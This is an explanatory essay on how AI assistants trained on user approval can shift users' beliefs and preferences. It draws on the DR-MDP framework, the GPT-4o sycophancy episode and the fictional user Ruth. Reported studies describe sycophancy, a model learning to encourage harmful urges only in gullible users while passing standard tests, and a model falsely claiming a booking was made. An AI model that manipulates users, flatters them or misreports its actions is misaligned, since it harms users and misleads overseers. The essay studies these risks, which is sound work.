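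Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations with Claude, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for values and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. Rates differed greatly by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

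#### Descriptions confirmed within one conversation

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. The distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, but many were about the user's own identity or abilities. In one group of conversations, users presented themselves as prophets or chosen ones. Claude emphatically confirmed this, and the users followed each confirmation with a larger claim.

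This is much like the loop in Ruth's case, except that it happens within a single conversation and the user supplies the description. No memory feature is necessary, because the claim and Claude's agreement both stay in the conversation's context. A more ordinary example than a user who believes he is a prophet would be one who calls herself hopeless at presentations and receives sympathy instead of a question about the workshop that went well. Sharma and colleagues don't report how common that is, and under their scheme it might count as mild or not count at all.

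#### Regret

Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations sampled (about 720), and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (about 270).

The second group included people who had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then came back upset. In a summary of about 50 such cases, they said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The model that wrote the summaries used illustrative wording, so these may not be their exact words.

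Regret is a useful sign because it comes from the person rather than from a researcher's idea of what is good for them. But it partly depends on luck. If an ex had replied warmly to the message the assistant drafted, the sender might never have felt that it wasn't really theirs. People can also regret a message that expressed their feelings perfectly, simply because the exchange ended badly. And the records include regret only when someone returns to the same conversation to express it. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

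#### Approval ratings

Claude's users can give a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues used the same scale to rate the potential for harm in more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three types of harm and across topics.

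When there were signs that harm had occurred, users who seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own gave far fewer thumbs up than average. Those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more than average. People can disapprove of a result they recognise as bad, but someone who is pleased to have a theory confirmed has no reason to.

The finding suggests that these conversations seldom feel harmful at the time, so a company couldn't rely on complaints to find them. But it doesn't prove that people prefer to hand over their judgment. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. A thumbs up also doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a more careful answer, and some of the users may have wanted help and got it.

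In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Conversations about high-risk topics became more common, but the share with potential for harm also rose within those topics. The researchers can't tell whether the cause was new models, more trusting users or a change in who gives feedback.

#### What a single transcript leaves out

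Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and did not follow users across conversations. Their method can find someone who asks Claude what to do fifty times in an afternoon, but it is poorly suited to finding someone like Ruth, whose pattern appears only across six months of conversations. One of those conversations contains a polite refusal to speak at a conference, and another contains a memo. A reasonable judge would rate both as harmless help with office work.

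Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations, and potential for harm was more common among vulnerable users. Their circumstances may have made them rely on Claude, or relying on Claude may have made their circumstances worse. A transcript can't show which, or what the same person would have done with a different assistant. The study also doesn't separate users with a memory feature from those without one, so it can't connect any of these patterns to a stored profile.

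### Slow influence may not build up

Much of the worry about user models depends on small effects accumulating. In the two-equation illustration, even a weak influence moved Ruth most of the way to a slowly changing profile. But the illustration assumes that each small effect lasts until the next one, and the evidence for this is mixed. The shift in values had almost disappeared by the next task, but in an experiment by Teng and colleagues, cited in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

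If the effect of each push fades before the next one, even months of them may have little lasting effect. Ruth asks her assistant about speaking only now and then, and between those conversations her colleagues keep inviting her to speak, whatever the assistant suggests.

But people may resist a profile less than an argument against their views, because a profile usually starts from something they have said about themselves. Ruth, for example, did dread two presentations. In the experiments on adverts, an implied label seemed to work mainly on people who already leaned that way, and Swann found that people resist descriptions that contradict a firm view of themselves. The assistant can also influence Ruth by drafting the memo, without convincing her that she is anxious.

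When a chatbot tries to persuade people, knowing something about them may add little. In a 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, tailoring the argument to a person's background or starting opinion had a small effect compared with choosing a different model, training method or style of argument. Sandra Matz and colleagues, however, found in 2024 that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. Neither study aimed to make people resemble their profiles.

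### What these studies did not measure

None of these studies gave similar people different descriptions and then checked whether each person moved towards the one they had received. Much of what they would have needed is available, though in separate experiments. Akbulut and colleagues showed that a chatbot can use a detailed profile for five days with about 10 per cent of participants dropping out. The distance that Li and colleagues calculated would work equally well with a user's profile in place of the chatbot's self-ratings. For a single trait, with everything on the same scale:

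- movement towards the profile = |before − profile| − |after − profile|

If Ruth rates her anxiety at 4 before and 5 after, and her profile implies 8, her distance from the profile falls from 4 to 3, so her score is 1. If a colleague goes from 4 to 3 and his profile implies 1, his distance falls from 3 to 2, so his score is also 1. Their average anxiety hasn't changed, but on average they have moved 1 point closer to their profiles.

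People could get a positive score by coincidence, for instance if everyone became calmer and most profiles described calm people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* addressed a similar problem when testing whether people had borrowed words from their chatbot. It compared each person's advice with their own conversation and with a stranger's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. A trial could similarly compare Ruth's movement towards her own profile with her movement towards a stranger's. If she had moved equally far towards both, her profile would probably not be the reason she changed.

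Data on behaviour outside the chat are also largely missing. People reported how comfortable they would be asking a friend for advice, but nobody recorded whether they asked one. They said they would act on the chatbot's advice, but Akbulut and colleagues did not check whether they had the difficult conversation they planned on the fifth day. This matters because Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that people readily follow personal advice from AI on their health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

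The studies also provide little evidence about b, the speed at which a profile adjusts to its user. The memory chatbot received a new summary of each person after every session, so the trial produced a series of profiles for each person. Comparing these would show whether an early entry remained after the person contradicted it, but Akbulut and colleagues don't report doing this.

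## Why training on user approval can reward changing the user

The chatbots in these trials had already been trained, so the trials can't show what that training encouraged. A company's training can reward an assistant for changing its users even if nobody at the company wants them to change.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each one, called the reward, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Training adjusts the model's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, to maximize the reward. When the reward comes from a user's approval, the model can increase it by giving her better answers or by making her easier to please.

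Suppose Ruth rates everything the assistant does for her. She wants to become a good speaker, so she needs blunt comments on her drafts, but she marks some of them down because they sting. If she gave up on speaking, she would ask for memos instead, which the assistant writes well, and she would approve of nearly all of them. Over a year, a policy that talks her out of speaking could get higher total ratings than one that coaches her. No one has to plan this, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

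### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The usual model of such decisions, a Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as Ruth having an invitation to speak or not having one.
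- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as drafting a refusal, outlining a talk or doing nothing.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each one, θ, includes everything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- R_θ is a reward function, one for each θ. It gives the value of an action as a person in that state of mind would judge it.
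- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new state of mind θ′.

The AI's action can therefore change the user as well as what she is judging. Because θ covers more than preferences, it can change even when her wishes don't. For example, if the assistant wrongly convinced Ruth that conference audiences are hostile, she would value a drafted refusal more, though she might still wish she gave talks.

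To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a baseline policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy π* that scores best on it gives the person's states of mind a different course from the baseline:

- P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

This definition covers influence whether or not it is intended, including side effects, and whether or not it is harmful. A good tutor would meet it. The baseline is awkward, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. For an assistant that Ruth uses every day, "doing nothing" would mean silence. A better baseline for isolating the effect of the assistant's model of her would be the same assistant without her profile.

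### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers as soon as the system stops. Bob's view of each action depends on which state he is in:

| Action | Value to Bob as he is now | Value to Bob once converted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
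| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up Bob's approval moment by moment, with each action judged by Bob as he is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

- real-time reward = the sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), judged by θₜ

The system loses 100 reward for the first piece of conspiracy content because the original Bob judges it, but gains 100 for each later piece because the converted Bob judges those.

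| Rounds counted | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it converts him and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When there are three or more rounds, the best policy converts Bob into someone who likes such content, although the original Bob would never want to see it, even if he came to like it.

If the original Bob dreaded conversion, he might put his loss at 1,000. Conversion would then take 13 rounds instead of three to give the higher total score. He could raise the figure again, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could then raise his too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores together also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them.

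That assumption can produce an even stranger result. In another of the paper's examples, a person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, those values rise to 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. Yet over ten rounds, leaving them alone earns 50, while influencing them in every round but the last earns 185, because the influence makes them score both options higher. Anyone who trains an assistant on star ratings should probably worry about this case more than about Bob, because people differ a lot in how generously they rate, and their mood also affects their ratings.

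### Letting the first or the last self judge everything

Final reward, which judges every action by the person's last state of mind, θ_H, makes Bob's case worse than moment-by-moment approval does. Hindsight seems a reasonable standard, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. But if the system shows Bob a single piece of conspiracy content, the Bob who looks back has already changed and scores it at 100. The original Bob's objection no longer counts, so the system is rewarded for converting him within one round.

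Initial reward scores every outcome by the user's preferences in his first state of mind, θ₀. The original Bob scores conspiracy content at −100, and that score stays fixed, so the system doesn't try to convert him. But if the company doesn't ask Bob what he wants until he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say he likes being one.

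The date of the question would matter in the same way for Ruth. An assistant that learned her wishes in October, when she was "not really a presentations person", would lose reward if she became curious in November about speaking. Current assistants may also serve an old preference even when they have no incentive to preserve it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of generated conversation in which the user's preferences changed. All of them chose the outdated preference more often than random mistakes would explain. The evidence of a change was usually a life event rather than a stated preference, and the models failed to infer the new preference from it.

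Optimizing for initial reward can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he doesn't pursue it. An AI that served his initial ambition would urge him into poetry and keep urging him even after he came to hate the life, which he would score at −10 a round. An AI optimizing for final reward would also push him into poetry but let him quit in the last round, presumably because he would then be ambitious again and, looking back, approve of having written poems.

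Real-time reward protects the poet because it counts his misery, but it leads the system to convert Bob. The objective that protects Bob, if the company asks him early enough, would leave the poet miserable. The paper compares five further objectives, which belong with the question of whose preferences an assistant ought to serve.

### Shorter and longer planning horizons

Bob is safe for two rounds, so a developer could try shortening the planning horizon, the number of rounds that training counts, until influencing the user no longer increases the total reward. This works for some kinds of influence. If training counts only ten rounds, a policy can't learn a plan that takes twenty, and it won't learn to take an early loss for a gain that comes after the tenth round.

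Other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click in the first round, and the user only later comes to distrust the service. The best policy over a single round is therefore to serve clickbait, while optimizing over a longer horizon takes the later distrust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

But a longer horizon also gives slow influence time to pay. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible states of mind, the outcome of each action is certain, and nobody can return from the second state to the first. Write r₂ for the average real-time reward per round that the system can obtain in the long run after the change, and r₁ for the best long-run average without it. If

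- r₂ > r₁

by any fixed margin, then every best policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The cost of getting there doesn't matter, however large, because the system pays it once and collects the margin for ever. Real people are less convenient. They drift back, stop using the product or get annoyed. The theorem shows that a long horizon can create the incentive, but it can't tell us how long a horizon Ruth's assistant would need, or whether any would be enough.

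A developer may not know what the horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's system appeared to have a horizon of one because it chose each video separately, but it chose the video that it predicted would lead to the most watching time over the whole session. Each time the company retrained the predictor on recent viewing, the predictor learned what tended to follow each choice under the current system, and the next version used those predictions to choose videos. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and a stable audience, this process arrives at the same policy as planning across the session. The effective horizon is therefore the period that the measure covers. An assistant that picked each answer by its predicted effect on whether Ruth is still a customer next month would have a horizon of a month, even if it was trained on one answer at a time.

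### Training on clicks, hearts and thumbs

Recommender systems are the closest match to real-time reward. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. But most recommenders in use count only the immediate response, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether those that plan further ahead have found harmful strategies in practice.

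Companies have since trained assistants on users' reactions too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to its assistant's replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a second model to predict hearts and added its prediction to the reward, alongside helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and safety, weighted at 0.3. When the prediction had a weight of 0.1, hearts from real users rose by 9.7 per cent. At 0.3, they rose by 28 per cent, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The assistant's tone became bubblier. Under heavy optimisation it also began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

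OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was off. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

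Both companies found that training on user approval makes a model more likely to try to please people. This is consistent with the finding that Claude's users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with potential for harm. Neither company reports whether users changed and then became easier to please. A farewell that gets a heart reaction influences the user for a second or two, which is a much smaller effect than converting Bob.

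### Why it helps to know who will be pleased

Suppose that the system serves many users instead of only Bob. One in fifty is like him, and the other 49 can't be converted and value every piece of conspiracy content at −100. Over ten rounds, compared with leaving users alone, converting a Bob gains 700 points and showing the content to anyone else loses 1,100. A policy that shows it to everybody loses more than 1,000 points per user on average. Even a policy that tries it once on each user and continues only with those it converts loses about 94. But a policy that can identify the Bobs in advance gains 14 points per user. The system therefore has an incentive to convert Bobs only because its user model lets it tell them apart from other users.

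Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce such a policy. They further trained Llama 3, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The rest were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their urges while still giving everyone else appropriate answers. It could do this without an explicit hint of gullibility, as long as something in the descriptions distinguished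 the groups.

Standard tests would have missed this behaviour because they didn't contain the cues that set it off. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but sometimes made the behaviour subtler. When the chatbot's booking tool failed, for example, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to claim that it had made the booking, while the one trained on filtered data learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

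The users in the therapy experiment were language models following instructions, and their susceptibility was fixed from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn which users to indulge, but not that it can learn to make users more susceptible. Another setting comes closer to showing that, with simulated users who were undecided about something such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

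They also noted that an assistant's memory could supply the cues. More recent work makes the user model part of the reward. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models on real conversations, using a reward model that takes account of each user's long-term history. As intended, the resulting models followed instructions better and suited individual users better. But when the reward depends on who is asking, training can also teach the model to draft refusals for people with histories like Ruth's because those drafts please them.

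For this purpose the entry "socially anxious" only has to predict which answers Ruth will approve of, even if it isn't true. The incentive pushes users towards whatever state gives the best ratings, whether or not that state matches their profiles. It matches Ruth's because the more she avoids speaking, the more she appreciates the memos. With a user whose profile reads "demanding editor", the assistant might slowly lower her standards, making her less like her description.

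### How far this applies to current assistants

Most training gives a policy far less opportunity to benefit from changing the user than Bob's case does. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says existing reinforcement learning methods for language models consider only people's immediate preferences. Training that scores each answer separately doesn't reward a plan that takes six months to work. Williams and colleagues tried counting up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models behaved no worse than with one or two. This was a limit of their 2024 method, and they expected better methods to remove it.

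Training on short exchanges still allows flattery. A model can endorse a false belief that the user reveals in a single prompt, which is the kind of sycophancy that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses. Companies have had trouble with this form of influence in practice.

The person who rates an answer is also often not the person who asked for it. When paid annotators provide the ratings, any incentive is to influence the annotators. The model usually has no information about individual annotators, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. If an annotator approves of the refusal that the assistant drafted for Ruth, the model may offer Ruth more refusals, but her own change of heart doesn't affect the reward. I don't think this removes the concern completely, because behavior learned to please annotators can carry over to users.

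Written principles are a third source of judgement in training. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI's reward signals include whether an answer follows it. In April 2025 that wasn't enough to outweigh the other changes. Principles also work less well on answers like Ruth's memos, which don't look wrong by themselves, than on answers that do, like the therapist's encouragement of drug use.

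Several practices push the other way. Long-term memory lets a policy recognise the same person a month later, and OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Rewards linked to repeated use extend the period over which a policy's effects on a user count towards its reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. They added that retention itself is much harder to predict from an answer, which for now limits how directly anyone can train on it. *Position* (2026) argues that usage-based pricing and retention targets strengthen the preference for whatever satisfies people quickly.

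Retraining on fresh conversations also matters, because a model trained on a fixed set of old chats can't learn from its own effects on people. The users in those chats were responding to some other model. When a company releases a model and trains the next version on the new conversations, those effects begin to appear in the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, and Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs up only to select training examples. But it also compared each new version with the previous one on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions it released increased engagement, one of them by 19.4 per cent on a measure of depth. A company that keeps the version people use most over a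 week is selecting for effects that last a week, whatever time horizon the training used.

*Long-term Measurements* proposes following users over time and penalising models whose users lose skills or slip into risky patterns. But this would also be the first time training directly rewarded models for changing people slowly. If the measure were Ruth's confidence after six months, an assistant could raise it by helping her rehearse, or by praising her until she gave more confident answers to the questionnaire.

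## Which preferences an assistant should serve when it helps form them

An assistant trained to raise Ruth's confidence might be working towards something she no longer wants. By October she prefers to avoid public speaking, and she says she is content. If a colleague invites her to join a panel at next year's conference and she asks the assistant to help her reply, it could draft another refusal, outline a short talk or ask what she would like to do. The right choice depends partly on which of her preferences count, because she would have wanted something different in March, and might want something different now if she had never used the assistant.

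According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026), most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also respect their values. That assumption offers little guidance when the system helped form those preferences.

### What she wants now

The case for drafting the refusal is that Ruth is an adult and this is her life. Only she has to sit on the panel or live with having missed it. An assistant influenced her preference, but other people influence everyone's preferences, and we don't dismiss a woman's love of running because a friend talked her into it. Overruling Ruth because of what she wanted in March would put her earlier wishes ahead of her current ones, even though she has to live with the result now.

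An assistant that respects a user's authority may still not know which of her instructions to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She wanted each thing when she asked for it, and her first request was an attempt to exercise authority over her later self.

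In its simplest formal version, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward, the AI plans only one round ahead and picks whatever the person rates highest at that moment:

- choose aₜ to maximise R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), judged by θₜ

With any horizon this short, the assistant would still draft refusals if they pleased Ruth today, and it wouldn't suggest a rehearsal that she would dislike today but be glad of in a month.

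The argument from authority also doesn't cover what the assistant did in June. It supports writing a refusal if Ruth asks for one, but she asked only for help with her reply, and the assistant chose to make it a refusal.

#### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. If we care only about satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Ruth's case is milder because nobody stopped her from speaking, but the assistant made refusing easier than accepting.

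Elster objected that adaptive preferences are not autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees and blames covert influence, where a person cannot be aware of the true explanation for her preference and so can't have decided on it for herself. By contrast, deliberately changing one's own wants, which Elster called character planning, may increase autonomy. If Ruth had decided in April that she was tired of conferences and had asked the assistant to help her stop minding, she could have reached the same preference autonomously. Colburn also allows that a person might choose covert methods, by asking someone skilled at changing people without their noticing to change her.

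Ruth hasn't noticed the pattern in the assistant's drafts, but someone could show her all of them together and see whether she keeps her preference. This test isn't conclusive, because knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

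Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen offer another criticism of adaptive preferences. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that people can adapt to very bad conditions, a common reason for not equating well-being with happiness. Nussbaum and Sen judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. By that standard, Ruth's contentment isn't enough to show that she is doing well, but she loses nothing by giving no talks as long as she still could. The concern is that months without practice may have made her less able to. But Nussbaum and Sen were mainly concerned with poverty and oppression, and a missed panel gives an assistant much weaker grounds for interfering.

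#### The charge of paternalism

Discounting what people say they want is risky even when the stakes are high. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* that public institutions should sometimes intervene when oppressed people have adapted in ways that harm them. Her approach, deliberative perfectionism, relies on an idea of human flourishing but aims to respect people's agency and serve their own deeply held desires. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account respects people in one sense but not in another. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader points out how often writers describe women in the global South as unable to make decisions or imagine a different future. An assistant that dismissed Ruth's contentment would be treating her in a similar way, based only on what she had typed.

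Adapting can also be sensible. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey notes that few critics would ignore adaptive preferences completely, and ancient philosophers such as the Stoics recommended wanting less. Ruth may simply have worked out that she likes writing.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) questions the idea of preference behind this dispute by arguing that people who have reconciled themselves to their circumstances may still prefer better ones, even if they don't actively want or pursue them. Ruth could therefore be content with memos and still choose the panel if the assistant offered equal help with both. The assistant could then respect her preferences without treating her contentment as proof of what they are.

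### When the record falls behind

An assistant usually serves Ruth's present preferences by consulting a record of her past ones. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when such a record influences people while the world around them changes. In its simplest version, the record follows the user at speed b, as Ruth's profile did in the earlier two-equation model, and the equation for the user gains one term:

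- x′ = x + a(m − x) + c(e − x)

Here x stands for the user's values, m for the record of them, and a, as before, for the strength of the assistant's pull. The new term moves her a fraction c of the way towards e, the values that would suit her circumstances best. If e itself moves by v at each step, she ends up following it at a constant distance:

- v(a + b) / (bc)

With the paper's default settings (a = b = 0.1, c = 0.05, v = 0.002), she trails by 0.08, twice as far as she would without the assistant's pull. With a stronger pull, a = 0.4, she trails by 0.2. But the gap between her and the record stays at v/b, or 0.02, so the record looks equally accurate however much the assistant holds her back. The model assumes that people use an assistant more when it matches them, so they keep using it even when it holds them back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

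Suppose Ruth's office starts deciding everything at public hearings, where memos have little influence. An assistant that kept serving her October preferences would slow her adjustment, though she would probably still feel that it understood her.

Much of this result follows from defining e as the best values for the user's circumstances, which assumes that keeping up with e is good. Tomašev and colleagues say that they aren't making ethical claims, and that resisting a social change may sometimes be morally necessary. They suggest updating the record faster and weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from e. The second remedy requires the assistant to know the answer to the disputed question of which values the user should move towards.

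### What she would have wanted without the assistant

The assistant could instead serve the preferences Ruth would have had if she had never used it. They would have come from her temperament, her work and the people around her. Nothing the assistant does affects these preferences, so it couldn't improve its score by changing them.

Carroll and colleagues call one version natural shifts reward. It judges each action from every state of mind the person might have been in by then if the AI had done nothing, weighted by how likely each one was:

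- natural shifts reward = the sum over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The standard can therefore change in the ways Ruth would have changed anyway. Suppose she could be in one of two states of mind and would value the assistant's help in each as follows, compared with its doing nothing (the numbers are invented).

| Action | If she wants to speak | If she would rather not |
|---|---|---|
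| Help her prepare a talk | +10 | −5 |
| Draft a refusal | −2 | +5 |
| Fix her budget spreadsheet | +3 | +3 |

If there was a 70 per cent chance that Ruth would still have wanted to speak, helping with the talk scores 5.5 and drafting the refusal scores 0.1. The assistant should then help with the talk, even though the actual Ruth would rate that at −5. If the chance was 40 per cent, the assistant should draft the refusal, which scores 2.2, while helping with the talk scores 1.

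Nobody can observe that percentage. A study of people like Ruth who had no assistant could estimate it for the group, but not what Ruth herself would have wanted. "Without the assistant" is also ambiguous, because she might have asked a colleague for advice or used another company's assistant that also suggested a memo.

Ruth would not necessarily be better off without the AI's influence. The committee chair who talked over her would still have been there and might have put her off speaking anyway. Kanwal and Tran (2026) concede in *Constructive Alignment* that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences were already developing under discrimination, addiction or violence. Carroll and colleagues add that the natural shifts reward can still produce harmful influence. Parfit's would-be poet keeps his ambition if left alone, so an AI serving that ambition would still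 push him into a life he hates.

Their constrained objective rules out influence altogether. The AI can maximise moment-by-moment approval, but only with policies that leave the person's states of mind on the same course as doing nothing:

- P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

Because θ includes beliefs and emotions, a strict reading would stop the assistant from telling Ruth that panel speakers get only five minutes each if knowing this would change how she feels about the invitation. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this objective.

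### What she would endorse on reflection

People have wants about their own wants, and Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that these help to make us persons. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) use his example of two addicts who act on the same craving. One endorses the craving and the other wishes he didn't have it, so only the first addict's action is fully his own. Suppose Ruth, who avoids giving talks, asks an assistant to decline an invitation to speak. If she wishes she were braver, the assistant has a reason to help her give the talk. If she is glad to be someone who works quietly, it should write the refusal.

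This is attractive because it looks beyond what Ruth wants at the moment but leaves the judgement to her. Many philosophers go further and ask what she would want if she knew more and thought longer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call serving such informed preferences a partial solution. It works well if Ruth has mistaken a relaxed discussion for a formal speech, but less well if she knows all the facts and her values have changed, because her new preferences are then neither better nor worse informed than her old ones. Thinking longer may not help either if she can't know what a panel would be like for her until she has been on one.

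More troublingly, an assistant can also shape how someone reflects on their preferences. Suppose Alice's assistant learned that she was more satisfied when it soothed her worries about her health than when it encouraged her to eat well. She might end up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approve of the assistant's help, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Ruth, too, may be grateful to the assistant for helping her accept who she is. Marilyn Friedman raised a similar objection to theories like Frankfurt's in 1986, pointing out that our higher-level desires may be as much a product of our upbringing as the wants they are supposed to judge.

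An assistant could try to avoid this by using one version of Ruth as the judge of everything, perhaps one who is well informed and free of bias. Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward:

- privileged reward = the sum over t of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), judged by a chosen θ*

They see nothing wrong with it if θ* really leads to good behaviour. But someone has to choose θ*, and the formula doesn't specify how. Serving θ* can also move the person away from it, as the poet's case shows, and people may aspire to a state of mind they could never reach.

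### What every version of her could accept

Carroll and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by requiring agreement. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as having no AI at all:

- EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀), for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward the policy π is expected to earn, measured throughout by θ. Of the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This objective is called ParetoUD, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It allows influence as long as no version of the person would be worse off.

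Suppose the assistant only helps with conference invitations. In the table above, the Ruth who would rather not speak vetoes help with a talk, and the Ruth who wants to speak vetoes refusing the invitation, so the assistant must do nothing. It must also leave Bob alone, because the original Bob would veto any conspiracy content.

The rule becomes stricter as the AI gets better at changing people, because Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce, including ones the company would never want. If some sequence of replies could make Ruth resent all help from machines, that version of her would also have a veto, even over the spreadsheet. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective can be very conservative, and suggest that if nothing else passes, developers should ask whether to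 build the system at all.

The rule can also be too permissive for an assistant that does many jobs, because it compares whole policies with having no assistant. If the assistant fixes two spreadsheets and coaches Ruth for the panel, the Ruth who would rather not speak gets 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, which is better than the 0 she gets without an assistant. Fixing two spreadsheets and drafting the refusal also passes. Neither package is better for both versions of her, so ParetoUD can't choose between them. An assistant that is useful enough at other tasks could therefore push her toward speaking or toward refusing.

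### How she came to want it

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that all eight objectives they compare share a limitation. A reward function can rate what the AI does, but it can't directly rate a person's change from one state of mind to another. Ruth may like who she is in October and still object to how she got there. That is a reason to judge the process that formed her preferences instead of choosing between them.

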